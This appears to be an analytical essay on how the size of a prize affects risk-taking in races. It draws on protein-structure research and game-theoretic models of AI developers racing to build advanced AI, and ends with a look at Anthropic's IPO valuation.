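About 6 percent of the less promising structures were in a race, meaning that another team was working on the same protein at the same time, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the promising ones. Teams finished the promising structures in around 20 months on average, about two and a half months sooner than the less promising ones. The promising structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a large difference.

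Adjusting for protein size, in case promising proteins are harder to work on, reduced the difference in quality by only about 10 percent. The difference also didn't come from careless scientists choosing the important projects, since the same senior researchers produced worse structures when they worked on more promising proteins. The evidence for a difference in speed was weaker, since that difference was no longer statistically significant when each researcher's own projects were compared.

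Structures of promising proteins may be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein's best answer to this objection comes from structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to solve as wide a range of protein structures as possible. These groups care less about being first and publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If difficulty were the cause, both kinds of team should have struggled with promising proteins, whereas competition should have produced a smaller drop in quality in the structural-genomics groups.

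| Promising structures compared with less promising ones | Structural-genomics groups | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower |

The structural-genomics groups spent more time on promising proteins, while other laboratories spent less. Their work was similar in quality on the least promising proteins, but a gap opened as the proteins became more promising. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two columns to competition, which they estimate shortens the work by about four months and lowers its quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this estimate cautious because structural-genomics researchers may also compete a little.

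The comparison assumes that promising proteins are harder by the same amount for both groups, but we can't be sure of that. The structural-genomics groups chose smaller and less studied proteins on average, and may have been able to avoid the most difficult of the important ones. Adjusting for size barely changed the result, but other things also make a protein difficult.

Hill and Stein ran an experiment in which they asked structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied its description. Those who expected to publish it in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent for those who expected to publish in a middling one. In answer to a separate question, those who believed a rival was almost certainly at work said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who believed there was almost certainly none. The threat of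 a rival also lowered an index of the checks they planned to make by 3.4 percent.

These answers support both steps of the argument, but the effect appears smaller than in the archive. A better project raised the perceived chance of a rival by 15 percentage points, while the six-month difference in speed came from a change of at least 80 points in that chance. If the effect is proportional, a better project would shorten the work by about one month. Only about one in ten of the scientists contacted answered, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check.

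Hill and Stein sent the same questions to researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, and received 8,237 replies in all. In every field, researchers planned to spend less time on a project when they had a rival, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. Structural biologists linked important projects with competition more strongly than the others did, probably because their field has a well-known list of unsolved problems. Fewer scientists compete for a valuable discovery when they disagree about which questions matter.

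### How much the second team loses

Bobtcheff and colleagues assume that the loser of a race gets nothing. *Race to the Bottom* leaves this open, but its companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), measures what the loser gets. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races in which at least two teams had finished the same structure before any of them had made it public. Because the work was already complete, the order of publication depended largely on chance, and little-known laboratories sometimes beat famous ones.

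Losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, but nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners', or 44 percent of the two papers' combined total, so the contest is far from winner-take-all.

Scientists believe the penalty is much harsher. In a survey, 822 structural biologists expected a scooped paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, whereas the estimate from the archive is about 3 percent. The table uses the earlier calculation to show how much this difference could matter. It gives the largest share of a paper's value that a researcher would give up to remove the extra risk of being scooped.

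| Extra risk of being scooped | Scooped paper loses 21% (measured) | Loses 59% (expected) | Loses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| 30 percentage points | 6% | 18% | 30% |
| 60 percentage points | 13% | 35% | 60% |

If researchers act on the penalty they expect, they will sacrifice nearly three times as much quality as the measured penalty would justify. The loss of quality described in *Race to the Bottom* would then come partly from researchers misjudging the prize, and better information would reduce it without any change in the rewards.

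But scientists may not be as mistaken as these averages suggest, because the penalty depends on how late the losing paper appears. Papers published within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those published about eight months later received about half as many. A researcher deciding whether to spend another half-year on a project risks losing by months, and expecting a 59 percent loss is not far off for a delay that long. Some of that larger penalty may reflect weaker teams taking longer to publish, so the true effect of delay is probably somewhere between the two figures.

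The prize also includes effects on a scientist's later career. Five years on, scientists who had lost a race were about 6 percent less likely to be adding structures to the archive, and their later work received 20 percent fewer citations. For those early in their careers, it received 34 percent fewer. A scientist without a permanent job might reasonably consider priority worth more than one paper's citations.

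Reputation also affects how citations are split. When a well-known laboratory published before a lesser-known one, it received 65 percent of their combined citations. When the lesser-known laboratory published first, it received only 46 percent. For either laboratory, publishing first rather than second raised its share by 11 percentage points.

Losers also have a reason to slow down, because they can recover some of the value by doing something different. Teams that learned they had been scooped before completing their structures took 1.4 years longer than those scooped after completing them. Teams in the first group often added further structures or focused their papers more on what the protein does.

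### What the rushing cost

A rushed discovery may do little harm if others can easily improve on it. For proteins, Hill and Stein found that later work recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. But a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, so the second team has to repeat most of the first team's work.

Solving a typical structure costs an estimated $120,000. Between about 19,000 and 55,000 structures in the archive repeat earlier ones, depending on how strictly one counts. At that price, the repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under other estimates of the cost per structure. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

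The higher figures are probably too high because they include every repeat, and laboratories can have reasons other than racing to solve a structure again. Even the lowest count includes some structures that somebody would have redone anyway. But the totals leave out the time lost. Rushing made the first version available only a few months sooner, while a better version took an average of 3.1 years to appear, which left scientists who needed an accurate structure worse off.

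Chemists who design drugs to fit a protein need a structure that resolves details of about 2.5 ångströms, or a quarter of a billionth of a metre. About 35 percent of structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of this. Fewer drugs target proteins whose structures miss the threshold, but this may be partly because companies work harder to get good structures of the proteins they want to target.

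These costs date from before AI could predict most structures. In July 2021, three years after the data on racing end, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predictions from the AlphaFold2 system, as Hill and Stein (2026) describe in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. A poor experimental structure may matter less now that scientists can compare it with a prediction.

### From crashes and poor structures to disasters

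Research on volatile funds concerns spread risk and provides little evidence about disaster risk. Crashes and badly fitted protein models are closer to disasters, because drivers and scientists accept them only as a by-product of going faster. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) models this kind of choice as a tournament in which an action improves performance immediately but may lead to a large loss.

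A crash can also harm rivals by taking them out of the race, and a poor structure can mislead researchers who had no part in the competition. Hill and Stein mention a case with more at stake. In its COVID-19 vaccine trial, AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half a dose, probably because of extreme time pressure. The error reduced scientists' confidence in the results, and correcting it would have meant starting again with new volunteers.

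A driver who crashes usually loses any chance of winning that day and may be injured, but a scientist who publishes a poor structure first still gets the credit. In the ferry example, the company accepted far more risk when an accident left the prize intact than when it also destroyed the prize. By the same reasoning, a bigger prize should have a stronger effect on rushed science than on crashes. The evidence suggests this, although Becker and Huselid's 28 races are too few to distinguish a weak effect from none.

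So the protein results are the better guide to dangers that appear only after the winner has collected the prize, such as a hidden defect in a product already on sale. If an accident would also make people lose the prize, they would probably give up less care than these results suggest. The racing results are the closer comparison for that case, and they provide only slight evidence that bigger prizes make contestants less careful.

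## What a larger prize does in models of the race to advanced AI

In most models of the race to build advanced AI, a disaster destroys the prize along with everything else, so even a company that cares only about winning has some reason to be careful. How much a larger prize adds to the danger depends on what the company would keep if a rival won, what it would lose in a disaster, and how much a little extra speed raises its chance of winning.

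### The gap between winning and losing

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids a disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and *e* is the payoff gap.

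Consider *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *e*, but only if the project succeeds, so the cut brings an expected gain of 0.01 × *se*/µ. The cut also makes the team's own project one percentage point more likely to end in disaster. That matters only if the team wins, which happens once in *n* races, so the expected cost is 0.01/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

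$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when *e* is 1 and zero when *e* is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", but it can describe money just as well as hostility. They fixed the value of success at 1 and of disaster at 0, so nothing in the model stands for the absolute size of the prize. To put the size back in, let the winner receive *W* and a surviving loser *B*, and let a disaster leave everyone with *D*. Rescaling these amounts gives

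$$e = \frac{W-B}{W-D}$$

The table applies this to two teams with µ = 1, assuming that a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

| Winner receives | Surviving loser receives | *e* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 0.5 | 0% |
| $40 billion | $10 billion | 0.75 | 33% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 0.9 | 44% |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 0.5 | 0% |
| Any amount | Nothing | 1 | 50% |

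A larger reward for the winner makes the race more dangerous if the loser's payoff stays the same, but teams behave as before if the loser's payoff grows in proportion. A larger reward also has no effect in the last row, where losing is already as bad as a disaster and the race is as dangerous as it can get for these two teams. If a disaster cost each team $100 billion instead of leaving it with nothing, *e* in the third row would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and both teams would choose full safety. So in the model, the danger depends on the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs, relative to what the winner would lose in a disaster.

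### Decisive races and what rivals know

Teams that know more about capabilities take different risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, since it will probably lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1 a team that leads by 0.2 accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. These are the average risks for two teams with µ = 1:

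| What teams know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Narrowing the payoff gap lowers the risk in every row, but by much less when teams know only their own capability. Risk in this model is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information can do harm.

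Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and had two states race for a dangerous military technology. A parameter *m* measures decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 95 percent if *m* is 30. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

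More decisive races are usually more dangerous. As decisiveness (*m*) approaches zero, both states choose full safety even if winning is worth much more than losing, because cutting corners hardly changes who wins.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When capabilities become public, two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and a payoff gap of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, even level states gain little from cutting corners, so the benefit of discouraging distant rivals outweighs the added risk when states are level. The warning against openness in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies to races in which a small lead nearly guarantees a win. But both papers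 find that teams are safest when they don't know their own strength.

Emery-Xu and colleagues picked cases from the history of nuclear weapons to show how their model works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb extra effort would bring a country. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, American work became secret and more hurried. In the 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to test the model.

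### Measuring the prize against the catastrophe

In these two models, only the winner's safety normally matters, because only the winner uses the technology. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the risk too, the race became more dangerous. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), by contrast, every player builds a version of the technology, and the most reckless player alone determines the risk for everyone.

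Each player chooses a number *x*, which is how loosely it restricts its technology. A higher *x* makes the technology stronger in the competition, but above some unknown level it causes a catastrophe. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, π if it wins, and 0 if it survives without winning. So π is the size of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe. A player with a π of 0.1 would accept a one-percentage-point higher risk of catastrophe in return for a ten-point higher chance of winning.

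Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, whose colleagues feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton at first thought it better to lose to the Nazis than to take any chance of that, which corresponds to a π of zero. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance was no more than about three in a million. If the bomb would have turned certain defeat into certain victory, this limit implies a π of about 0.000003.

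To see when players stop loosening their restrictions, start with *N* players who have all chosen the same *x*, and let one of them raise it by 1 percent. Its chance of winning goes up by α(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points, where α measures decisiveness. With two players and α = 1, that is a quarter of a point. Meanwhile, the chance that everyone survives falls by ε percent. Polborn calls ε the survival elasticity. A catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus the π/*N* it can expect from the contest. The player therefore leaves *x* alone only if

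$$\alpha\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\pi \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\pi}{N}\right)$$

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives

$$\frac{(N-1)\,\alpha\,\pi}{N\,(N+\pi)} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The left side measures the temptation to loosen restrictions. With two players and α = 1, it is 0.02 when π is 0.1, 0.17 when π is 1 and 0.42 when π is 10. In an example where the risk rises in proportion to *x*, the corresponding probabilities of catastrophe are about 2, 14 and 29 percent. The temptation never exceeds 0.5 and the probability never exceeds 33 percent, however large the prize, because a catastrophe also takes away the player's chance of winning it.

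Even a small prize can lead to a high risk of catastrophe if the competition is decisive. If α is 30, a prize worth only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe leads to a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. Polborn proves that for any prize above zero, some level of decisiveness makes all players abandon every restriction.

The chance of catastrophe also rises when the prize is worth more to only one player. If three players all have a π of 0.1 and α is 1, the chance is about 2 percent, but it is 14 percent if the prize is worth ten times as much to one of them. The other two take as much risk as that player, because holding back would make them less likely to win without making anyone safer. For the same reason, total recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium in this model. The figures above assume that the players reach the least dangerous equilibrium.

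### What a company keeps without winning

In Li Gan's model, each of *N* AI laboratories has a business worth *B*, which it keeps even if it loses the race, as long as no laboratory causes a catastrophe. The winner also gets a commercial prize, Π. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Using more gets it to the finish sooner but leaves less time for safety research to take effect. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

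Arriving first helps a laboratory win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A parameter κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

A laboratory that arrives a month earlier gains in two ways. It receives its money a month sooner, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate. It also improves its odds of winning. When all the laboratories are level, a month's lead adds κ(*N* − 1)/*N*² to its chance of the prize. As a proportion of everything it can expect to have, Π/*N* + *B*, that is worth

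$$\frac{\kappa(N-1)}{N}\cdot\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}$$

On the other side is the danger. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay at every laboratory would reduce the cumulative hazard. (Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of 0.12 means an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.) A laboratory that delays alone achieves only one *N*th of this reduction, since its rivals' systems are as dangerous as before. It will accept the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two gains together. Multiplying by *N*, it needs

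$$V \;\ge\; Nr + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\,\Pi}{\Pi+NB}$$

Gan calls the right side the racing hurdle. If the laboratories agreed on a common pace, they would take another month whenever *V* was at least *r*, because one of them wins the prize however fast they all move.

The prize affects the hurdle only through the fraction Π/(Π + *NB*), its share of what the whole industry stands to gain. If the prize and the existing businesses both double in value, the hurdle stays the same, just as the ferry company's choice depended only on the ratio *F*/*W*. The table shows what Gan's baseline implies for three laboratories if each has a business worth $100 billion.

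| Prize | Share of industry value | Racing hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.75% | 0.3% | 12% |
| $100 billion | 25% | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| $300 billion | 50% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| $900 billion | 75% | 12.0% | 95% | 81% |

The first $100 billion of the prize has a larger effect than the next $800 billion, partly because laboratories in the last row have no more computing power to speed up with, since the model reserves 5 percent for safety research. Under a common pace, they would devote only 0.06 percent of their computing power to capability and take 69 months instead of 18 to finish, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

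Gan calibrated the model to produce the third row, taking the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and choosing κ so that laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The differences between this row and the others show the effect of the prize. The direction of those differences follows from the formula, but only if delay makes development safer. If nobody learned anything from safety research, moving slowly would only add months of exposure, and laboratories would go as fast as they could with or without a prize.

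### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Laboratories in this model move too fast for two reasons. They compete for a prize, and each takes into account only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan removed one reason at a time to estimate how much each contributes.

At the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when laboratories race and 6 percent when they move at a common pace, a gap of 69 percentage points. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance falls to 12 percent, so by this measure the contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap. But if laboratories first count the full danger of their own research, the chance falls to 33 percent with the contest still running, and removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

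The answers differ because the effects of the two causes multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger acts as though the rewards for speed were three times as large. There is little reward to multiply if the contest is removed, and a laboratory that counted all of the danger would find the prize much less tempting.

| | Full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe | Full speed carries a 25% chance |
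|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common pace | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The lower the assumed danger, the less safety laboratories gain by delaying, and the smaller the prize needed to explain why they race. If full speed carries less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, impatience and undercounting alone lead laboratories to spend half their computing power on capability. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the danger of development at full speed should be higher than these general estimates, which seems right, but it is unclear how much higher.

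Gan says that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The model shows that a contest *could* account for most of the excess danger, but it doesn't support any particular percentage. Whether the figure is 91 or 39 percent depends partly on the accounting method.

### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In Polborn's model, a single developer takes no risk because it has nobody to beat. Risk-taking is highest with two developers, and each additional rival makes all of them more careful. In most other models of AI races, adding competitors increases risk-taking.

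The table uses Polborn's formula with α = 1 and a risk that rises in proportion to *x*.

| Prize relative to loss from catastrophe (π) | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 8% |
| 10 | 29% | 34% | 31% |
| Extremely large | 33% | 40% | 47% |

Adding a player has two effects. A small advantage is less likely to beat several rivals than one, which reduces the temptation to take risks. But each player also expects a smaller share of the prize, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe. When π is small, players mostly fear the catastrophe itself, and the second effect hardly matters. When π is large, they mostly fear losing the prize, and adding a third player increases risk-taking. The switch comes at exactly π = 1 for a third player and at π = 5 for a fourth.

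Polborn proves the claim about two players only for a π of up to 1 and considers this a mild restriction. A player with a π of 1 would be indifferent between safe defeat and an even chance of victory or catastrophe, and almost anyone would refuse that bet if the catastrophe meant their own death. But a company that counts only its profits can have a much higher π. A start-up worth $10 billion pursuing a $100 billion prize has a π of 10, and a third competitor then raises the danger from 29 to 34 percent. The effect of extra rivals therefore depends on whether those in charge consider their own deaths or only their financial losses.

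The other models also differ in how they assign the danger. In Polborn's, a player that goes further than the rest is responsible for all of the added risk and suffers the full loss. In Gan's baseline, each additional laboratory reduces the share of the total danger that any one of them controls and adds a rival from whom the prize can be won. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. In a variant where each new laboratory brings its own full measure of danger, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

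Armstrong and colleagues likewise find that more teams usually mean more danger. With *e* = 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent when the teams know nothing about capabilities. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

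*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Polborn's earlier model. It studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom if one of them succeeds. A firm that puts more into speed has less left for safety, whereas players in the earlier model could loosen or tighten their restrictions without using any resources.

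On balance, more rivals seem likely to add danger when the developers are companies. In Polborn's own model, at least a third competitor does so when the prize is large relative to what the company would lose. And if any company's system might cause the catastrophe, more companies mean more chances for one to go wrong. Adding a second developer probably matters more than adding any later one.

A larger prize could also attract more rivals, as important proteins attracted more laboratories. This effect may be limited, because Naudé and Dimitri (2018) found in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-take-all race.

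### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the expected payoff from reaching AGI is positive for the firms in the race when there are fewer than a critical number of them. With more firms than that, the expected payoff is negative, but they race anyway.

A simple example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how this can happen. A company is developing AGI alone. It has a 70 percent chance of winning $100 billion and a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost every company $100 billion. Its expected gain is therefore $40 billion. A second company must decide whether to join. If it does, the two will be equally likely to win, and their hurry will raise the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

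- If the second company stays out, it expects to lose $30 billion, because the catastrophe would hit it anyway.
- If it joins, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, so it expects to lose $10 billion.

Once the second company joins, both expect to lose $10 billion, and each would prefer that nobody were developing AGI. Neither will leave, because leaving would increase its expected loss to $30 billion.

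Joining the race gives the second company a 30 percent chance of the prize but adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing $100 billion. Any prize above about $33 billion, a third of the possible loss, is therefore enough to make joining worthwhile. If joining added nothing to the danger, any prize would be enough, and the size of the catastrophe would be irrelevant. Tan finds that in this extreme case rivals race as if the risk weren't there.

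A company's decision to race is therefore weak evidence that it thinks the race is worth running. This could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and invest billions in the same technology, as UChicago Harris (2026) points out in an account of the research. Other possible explanations are that they expect to be more careful than their rivals, or believe the danger is smaller than they say in public.

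Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. It raises the danger when the number of firms is above the critical number, but can lower it when there are fewer firms, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety.

### Reasons to wait for a rival

A company can sometimes have a reason to go second even when there is a prize for being first. In Choi and colleagues' model, two companies choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it for one more period. Releasing the system shows whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. If only one company releases early and its system is safe, that company keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

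In this example, testing would find every fault. Having the market to itself is worth $100 million a period to a company, and an unsafe system costs the company $450 million in liability. Each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, but the companies use similar methods, which raises the chance that both systems are safe to 72 percent. A company that releases early and alone expects to lose $10 million in the first period, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 450 is −10, but it gets a larger share of the second period's market if both systems are safe.

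| First mover's later market share | Expected value of the extra share | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival releases early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $3.6 million | Wait | Wait |
| 60% | $7.2 million | Wait | Release |
| 70% | $14.4 million | Release | Release |

If both release early, they split the market and the liability, so each expects to lose only $5 million in the first period. A 60 percent share is therefore enough to make a company follow its rival but not to make it go first. Choi and colleagues describe this middle case, in which each company rushes only if it expects the other to, as a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. With a 70 percent share, both rush whatever they expect. Each then makes $39 million over the two periods, but would have made $44 million if both had tested first.

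A larger payoff advantage for the first mover makes early release more likely. But if testing finds nothing and the two systems share all their faults, a company can let its rival go first and learn whether its own system is safe without the risk of releasing it. With the same figures and a 55 percent share for the first mover, a company whose rival has released early expects $36 million from waiting and $35 million from releasing too, so it waits. If the first mover's share is 60 percent, waiting is worth only $32 million, and both release.

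Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the timing of release depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. When the risk is low, companies release too early. At higher levels of risk, they release later than would maximise their joint profit, because each hopes the other will release first so that it can learn from the result. When the risk is high enough, neither releases early, and neither would if they coordinated.

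### When danger slows the race

In many of these models, firms choose once, before they see what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at any time and respond to each other. Instead of competing for a single prize at a finish line, each firm earns profits throughout, which rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The level of capability that society can safely handle also rises, but more slowly than the capability of a firm moving at full speed. Once the leading firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

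Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 4 percent a year if both go at full speed, and safety advances half as fast as capability does at that speed. If the firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 2 percent a year without any risk. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, so both do better by holding back if the danger from racing is equivalent to at least a 2 percent chance of disaster a year. If profits grew twice as fast with capability, this threshold would be 4 percent. Multiplying all profits by ten would not change the threshold, because the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. The incentive to race depends on how much more the firms earn by advancing, relative to what they earn already.

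Holding back has to be worthwhile for each firm separately as well as for both together. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety, then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. The firms need no agreement or regulator for this. The risk depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses reduces the danger, and its rival also has profits to protect.

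This result is more hopeful than Tan's and rests on different assumptions. Firms must be able to see their rivals' progress, and they find it harder to hold back when new capabilities stay hidden until release. They also already earn profits that a disaster would destroy. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so the same two firms could do either, even with the same profits and risks.

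## Whether AI developers fit the argument

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, became the first developer of frontier AI systems to sell shares to the public. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.3 trillion at almost the same share price, so the two must count different shares. Anthropic clearly has a lot to lose. How that affects its behaviour depends on whether investors were paying for a business that Anthropic keeps as long as it avoids disaster, or for a prize that it collects only by beating its rivals.

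### Whether a lead lasts

Winning a race is worth a great deal only if the winner stays ahead long enough to profit. So far, leads in AI have been short. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also finds that the group of developers offering the best performance available at a given price grew from two to eight in three years, and that developers usually stayed in it for only a few months. In autumn 2026 the top position changed hands within weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow some months behind.

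These counts somewhat overstate the competition at the very top, because a cheap model can be the best at its price without being among the most capable. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. But the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, so a company can't keep charging a high price for something its rivals have learned to do.

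Suppose the company with the best model earns an extra $2 billion a month. If rivals catch up after four months, being first is worth $8 billion. If they never catch up, and the company discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, being first is worth $240 billion. A company that sees a 10 percent chance of its next lead being permanent, and otherwise expects it to last four months, would value that lead at about $31 billion, nearly four times the value of a four-month lead. We therefore can't tell from the record of the past three years how large a prize the companies think they are racing for.

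A future lead might last. The more people use a model, the more data its developer has to improve it, and customers who have built their software around one model may find it costly to switch. The OECD lists both among the risks to competition, along with the possibility that developers will keep their most capable models for selected customers.

The OECD also mentions AI that improves itself, which is the basis of the most common argument for a single decisive prize. Suppose two companies do research at the same speed and one is two months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. When the rival reaches the same point two months later, the leader has done work that would have taken four months at the old speed, so its lead in capability has doubled. But the rival then speeds up too, and still reaches each new level two months after the leader. Faster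 research makes a lead more valuable while it lasts. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those two months for something its rival can't copy, such as signing long contracts with most of the large customers.

Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share-offering document, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. It would be odd to tell investors that the business depends on winning this race if its leaders believed that every lead would vanish in a few months, although a company selling shares has some reason to exaggerate the importance of its plans.

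Others are less sure where the profits will end up. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from an American think tank, leaves open whether customers will pay a premium for the best model or mostly settle for a cheap one that is good enough. In the second case, the leading developer would win a much smaller prize, and more of the profit might go to companies that make chips or run data centres. The OECD notes that Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI chips in 2023 and that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market.

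### What is inside a trillion-dollar valuation

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent in three months, and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz. That is an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion for the quarter, or $7.4 billion a year at that rate. We can use these figures for a rough version of Jie Gan's breakdown of a bank's market value.

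| Part of Anthropic's value at the first day's close | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Cash, including money raised in November | Up to $240 billion |
| Present profits continuing for ever, discounted at 10 percent | $74 billion |
| Everything else | About $1,440 billion |

More than four-fifths of the value is in the last row. Lowering the discount rate to 5 percent would double the second row but barely change the third. The second row is a high estimate of existing rent, because adjusted profit leaves out some costs and includes the return investors need on their money, which is not rent.

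However, the prize for winning is only part of the last row. A company whose revenue grows by 45 percent in a quarter can expect to earn much more than it does now, and any competent developer that survived would get some of that growth. If demand for AI grows quickly enough, the company in third place may also become very profitable. The share price reflects both the expected prize and this expected growth. It also moves a lot for reasons unconnected with safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $91.88 on 4 December, 11 percent above the previous day. That one-day gain of over $160 billion is more than twice the estimate for all of Anthropic's present profits.

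If most of the last row is a prize, the ratio of existing rent to prize is very low. Suppose investors saw a one-in-three chance of Anthropic winning a prize worth $4.3 trillion and expected nothing more if it lost. That alone would account for the $1,440 billion. Even if we counted all of the cash as existing rent, the ratio would be about 1 to 14. In the ferry example, the company with a ratio of 1 to 4 already accepted a 25 percent risk of disaster, not far below the maximum. If instead Anthropic would get the growth anyway, it could lose almost the whole $1.75 trillion, which gives it a strong reason to be careful.

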